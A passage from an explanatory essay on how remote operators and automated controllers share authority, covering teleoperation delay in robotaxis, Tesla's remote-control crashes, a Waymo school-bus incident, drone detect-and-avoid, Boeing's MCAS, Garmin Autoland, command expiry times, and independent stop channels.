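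A car in traffic can't keep pausing like this. In a 2019 simulator study by Neumeier and colleagues, 28 people drove with various delays, and about 300 milliseconds was enough to make their driving worse. Varying the delay during a drive did not consistently worsen it further. Robotic surgery seems to have a similar limit. In 2014, Xu and colleagues tested delays of up to a second on a surgical simulator and rated 200 milliseconds or less as ideal and 800 or more as very difficult.

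Senator Markey's office (2026) cited the driving study in letters to robotaxi companies and argued that guidance based on out-of-date images and sound could be unsafe even if the operator only advises the car. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, accepted in its reply that an operator's information might be out of date, but said its car would not follow guidance that conflicted with reality. Waymo described a case in which this kind of check worked. A remote agent suggested a path, and the car delayed taking it because it had detected a cyclist about to cross.

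### Tesla's speed limit and its remote crashes

Tesla lets its staff drive a car directly, but only as a last resort. In its letter to Senator Markey, Tesla says that an operator can take control only when the car is moving at 2 miles an hour or less, and can then drive at up to 10. The car also has to start from a standstill, and the system checks the connection and the car's condition before accepting commands. Tesla says it allows this so that an operator can move a car from a dangerous place without waiting for a first responder or a field worker.

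The speed limit reduces the effect of delay. In the 1.5 seconds between picture and response in the example above, a car at 10 miles an hour travels 6.7 metres instead of 22.5. Waymo, whose agents only advise, limits its tool for moving a stopped car to 2 miles an hour.

Tesla's reports to the US road safety regulator include five collisions under remote control, according to UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes the first three. Tesla has not published its delay, so the last column assumes 300 milliseconds:

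| Date | What the car hit | Speed | Distance travelled in 300 milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A metal fence, after climbing a kerb | 8 mph | 1.1 metres |
| January 2026 | A construction barricade | 9 mph | 1.2 metres |
| May 2026 | A hidden tree stump | 2 mph | 27 centimetres |
| August 2026 | A parked SUV | 0.4 mph | 5 centimetres |
| August 2026 | A rubbish container | 1 mph | 13 centimetres |

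Delay probably doesn't explain the three slowest crashes, because the car hardly moved during the delay. An operator who relies on cameras can have an up-to-date picture that doesn't show the stump. Having a person in the car doesn't necessarily solve this either. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that a safety monitor was behind the wheel in the first two crashes.

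Electrek points out that every remote intervention in the crash reports ended in a collision, but companies file these reports only after a crash, so successful interventions wouldn't appear in them. Tesla doesn't disclose the number of interventions, so nobody outside the company can calculate how risky remote driving is. All five crashes happened below the 10-mile-an-hour limit, which makes a collision less severe but doesn't prevent it.

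### A wrong answer about a school bus

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside approached a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out, so the law required traffic to stop. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop.

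The car then sent a query to a remote agent in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered no, and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus, including one that followed the Waymo, and nobody was hurt.

The NTSB has not yet determined why the agent was wrong, but the agent's answer made the car less safe because the car had already stopped. The car could reject advice, but that didn't help because it had requested help with a question it could not answer confidently itself. A car can check a suggested path against its own sensors, but those sensors are less useful for checking the answer to a question they could not resolve.

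It could still weigh the answer against what it already knew. Suppose the car is 80% sure that the bus is loading children, and agents give the wrong answer 2% of the time. After the agent says no, the chance that the bus is loading is

(0.8 × 0.02) ÷ (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.98) = 7.5%

If passing a loading bus is 100 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should wait unless the chance that the bus is loading is below about 1%. The car could also ask a second agent, who should see the picture but not the first agent's answer.

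Waymo also had problems with school buses beyond its remote agents. It recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to update their software, and the US regulator later opened a further inquiry because most of the violations came after the company said the fix was complete. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

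In another case, human instructions came after the urgent part was over. A Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, California, and stopped almost at once in its lane. The NTSB reports that a remote agent called the emergency number and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until police arrived. The child had minor injuries. The car handled the braking, and neither of the agent's tasks required a split-second response.

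### An aircraft that calculates how long it can wait

An uncrewed aircraft on a collision course may have time to wait for its pilot, or may have to turn by itself. Tabassum, Bai and Kleski (2020), in *Detect-and-Avoid with delayed pilot commands*, divide the authority according to how much time is left. Their method has these steps:

1. Before the flight, a computer simulates 1.5 million paths that two aircraft might take. Each situation has six measurements, which include the distance between them and the other aircraft's speed and heading.
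2. A Markov decision process, the method that the office assistant Friday used for meetings, chooses between waiting and manoeuvring. It rewards waiting but heavily penalises coming closer than the required separation.
3. The computer averages the time before the aircraft come too close, weighting each path by its probability. This produces a map of waiting times.
4. In flight, the aircraft finds its current situation on the map. If the waiting time is longer than the expected communication delay, it waits for the pilot. Otherwise, its own avoidance system takes over.

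If the pilot's command arrives in time, another program takes it into account when choosing the manoeuvre, so the aircraft flies more as the pilot would. Simply averaging the pilot's command with the avoidance system's would be dangerous, because if one chose to turn left and the other right, the aircraft would fly straight ahead.

In 1,000 simulated encounters, the aircraft never came closer than the required separation. It received 21% more of the pilot's commands with the waiting map than without it, and on average it strayed from its planned route by almost the same distance either way. The method gave the pilot more influence without any measured loss of safety, but the results don't show that the late commands made flights safer.

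An average waiting time can also be too long. If half the likely paths lead to a conflict in 10 seconds and half in 50, the average is 30, but an aircraft that waits 20 seconds will be too late in half the cases. A more cautious map would use the shortest plausible time. The simulations also assumed a constant delay, which a real radio link may not have.

### MCAS and a system that would not stay off

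Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The pilots were on board, so they had no radio delay, but they could not make their override last. MCAS, a system meant to keep the aircraft's handling consistent, pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the nose was too high. It relied on one sensor at a time, and in both crashes that sensor gave false readings.

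Pilots could interrupt MCAS with a switch on the control wheel that moved the tail surface the other way. But MCAS could start again if the sensor still read too high five seconds after they released the switch. In the first crash, Lion Air 610, the crew countered it more than 20 times before they lost control. They didn't know the system existed because Boeing had not described it in the pilots' manual.

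A separate pair of switches could keep MCAS off, but they also cut power to the motor that pilots used to adjust the tail. On the second flight, Ethiopian Airlines 302, the crew used these switches and then could not turn the manual wheel against the force of the air. The power came back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Boeing's redesign, which the US aviation authority approved in November 2020, compares readings from two sensors and disables MCAS if they disagree. MCAS now acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and never so strongly that pilots can't counter it by pulling on the control column.

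### The first emergency use of Autoland

Garmin's Autoland gives a clearer choice to a pilot who can still act. A person on board can activate it without waiting for it to detect an unresponsive pilot, according to AOPA's *King Air autolands in Colorado* (2025). A pilot can cancel it by pressing the autopilot disconnect button.

After the emergency near Denver in December 2025, early reports suggested that the two pilots had passed out. Autoland had also broadcast a radio message reporting pilot incapacitation.

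The aircraft's operator corrected this, saying that both pilots remained conscious and capable throughout (Aviation A2Z, 2025) and that Autoland had engaged automatically. The pilots chose to leave the system on, according to heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*.

The flight is therefore good evidence that Autoland can land an aircraft in a real emergency, although the pilots were conscious. It did not test the override, because neither pilot tried to cancel. It also showed that an automatic system can give people outside the aircraft false information about who is able to take control. An air traffic controller who believes the pilots are unconscious may stop trying to reach them.

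### Expiry times and preconditions

An expiry time prevents a controller from carrying out a command after the reason for it has gone. At the pumping station, engineers can calculate it from how quickly things could get worse:

expiry time = (temperature limit − reading the operator saw) ÷ fastest plausible rate of rise

If the limit is 82 °C and the temperature rises 1 °C a minute, an order based on a reading of 62 °C should lapse after 20 minutes. The 20 minutes start at the reading, not when the operator presses the button. The order she gave from her frozen screen would therefore lapse at minute 22, and the controller could still shut the pumps down. If a second fault might double the rate of heating, the order should lapse after 10 minutes.

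May Mobility told Senator Markey that its system prevents its cars from executing expired commands. A reliable time stamp also makes it harder for an attacker to record a genuine command and resend it later.

Preconditions address a different failure, in which the controller acts on a belief that its own sensors contradict. The operator could order the pumps to keep running only while the reading is below 70 °C. At 75 °C the controller would reject the order, send her the current reading and request a new decision. Tesla's checks before remote driving are preconditions of this kind. Preconditions can cover only what the machine can measure, so a command may still need an expiry time, for example in case a cyclist is approaching from behind a van.

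### Stopping the machine and keeping it stopped

With a second, independent way to stop the machine, people can still intervene when one link breaks. Suppose each of two channels fails on 1% of attempts. If the failures are independent, both channels fail once in 10,000 attempts. But if a shared power supply causes half of each channel's failures, both fail about once in 200. The station's owner could send one stop signal over the internet and another over a radio link with its own battery. The second signal should act on the pumps through separate equipment, so that it still works if the controller has crashed.

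The stop should lead to a safe state, because cutting the power can replace one danger with another. The machinery standard IEC 60204-1 distinguishes a stop that removes power immediately from one that first uses the power to bring the machine to rest. A power cut at the pumping station could send a pressure wave through the pipes and turn off the thermometer and the radio. On the 737 MAX, the switches that stopped MCAS also disabled the powered control that the pilots needed to recover.

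The controller should not re-engage silently after an override, because it could undo a human decision that the person believes still holds. It should ask before it resumes, or at least announce that it is about to. But it need not always stay off. A doctor can suspend shocks from many implanted defibrillators by holding a magnet over the device, which resumes normal operation when the doctor removes the magnet. The doctor can see when the override ends, and the patient might die the next day if the device stayed off.

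### Display, practice and records

A clear display of who has control prevents two people, or a person and a machine, from both steering or each leaving it to the other. Airbus airliners have a sidestick for each pilot and add the two inputs together unless one pilot presses a button to take priority. Both pilots then see lights and hear a message indicating who has control. A remote operator also needs to see how old her data is. The pumping station's operator might have asked for a new reading if the screen had shown "62 °C, 13 minutes ago".

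Drills prevent an override from failing for lack of practice. Boeing assumed that pilots would react to an unwanted MCAS movement within about four seconds. In 2020, a US House committee reported that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to react in a simulator in 2012. Operators should practise with frozen pictures, dropped links and commands that the machine refuses, because these conditions make overriding hard.

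Logs should record when the sensors captured the picture, when the operator saw it, when she sent the command, and when the machine carried out or rejected it. Without these times, investigators may be unable to tell a bad decision from a good one that arrived late, and the owner may then fix the wrong fault. May Mobility does not keep the raw data streamed to its agents after a session, but it records their screens, which could preserve what an agent saw.

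### Who should prevail when person and machine disagree

Long before remote operation made the question harder, aircraft designers disagreed about whether pilots should be able to override the computer's limits. In normal operation, the flight computers on modern Airbus airliners block commands that would exceed certain limits, such as the load on the airframe. Boeing's 777 lets pilots exceed comparable limits by using extra force. Airbus's approach protects against a panicked or mistaken pilot, while Boeing's lets the pilot exceed the limits if the computer is wrong or if damaging the aircraft is the only way to save it.

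People who want the person to prevail can point to MCAS, which acted on fresh but false data. The pilots could tell that the aircraft was not behaving as it should, and a machine with a broken sensor may be unable to detect this on its own. The operator may also know things that no sensor measures, such as that firefighters need the water. If the machine could overrule her, she would be responsible for a decision she could not change.

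The case for letting the machine decide is strongest when the operator is far away. The machine has newer information, can respond in milliseconds, and can refuse a path that has become unsafe since the operator chose it. Security is another reason. Aurora says nobody can remotely control the steering, brakes or accelerator of its trucks, so an attacker who broke into its systems could not drive one. The ground collision system on the F-16 acts without waiting for the pilot, but the pilot can interrupt it.

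A compromise is to make authority depend on the age of the operator's information. Suppose an operator makes the right choice 95% of the time when her picture is still accurate and 50% of the time when it isn't, while the controller is right 85% of the time. She is more likely to be right than the controller as long as there is at least a 78% chance that her picture is still accurate. At the junction where something changes every 30 seconds, her decision should therefore prevail if her picture is less than about 7.5 seconds old. At a plant where relevant changes come once an hour, the limit is about 15 minutes.

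Critics can object that an operator's picture can be wrong for reasons other than age. Checking its age would not have helped with the hidden stump, and the school-bus agent might have been wrong even with a perfect link. Under the rule, a faulty clock could also make the controller reject every command, and an attacker could defeat good commands by delaying them. The controller's 85% may be an average from ordinary days, when its sensors were working.

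Treating orders to stop differently from orders to move or continue can answer part of this objection. Where a safe state exists, the machine could obey any genuine order to stop, however old the operator's picture, because a needless stop usually does little harm. Before obeying an order to move or continue, it would check the age of the operator's picture and the readings from its own sensors, and it would tell the operator at once if it refused. For manoeuvres that can't be stopped safely, people would have to decide beforehand which orders the machine may refuse.

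Companies still have to settle details such as whether a car should move after a collision before a person responds. Waymo told Markey in a letter that its cars are designed to pull over when they detect a collision, whether or not a person confirms the crash. After the Cruise accident, Koopman proposed that the car should stay still until remote staff have had a chance to answer. If the car moves first, an agent's correct order to stay put could arrive too late.
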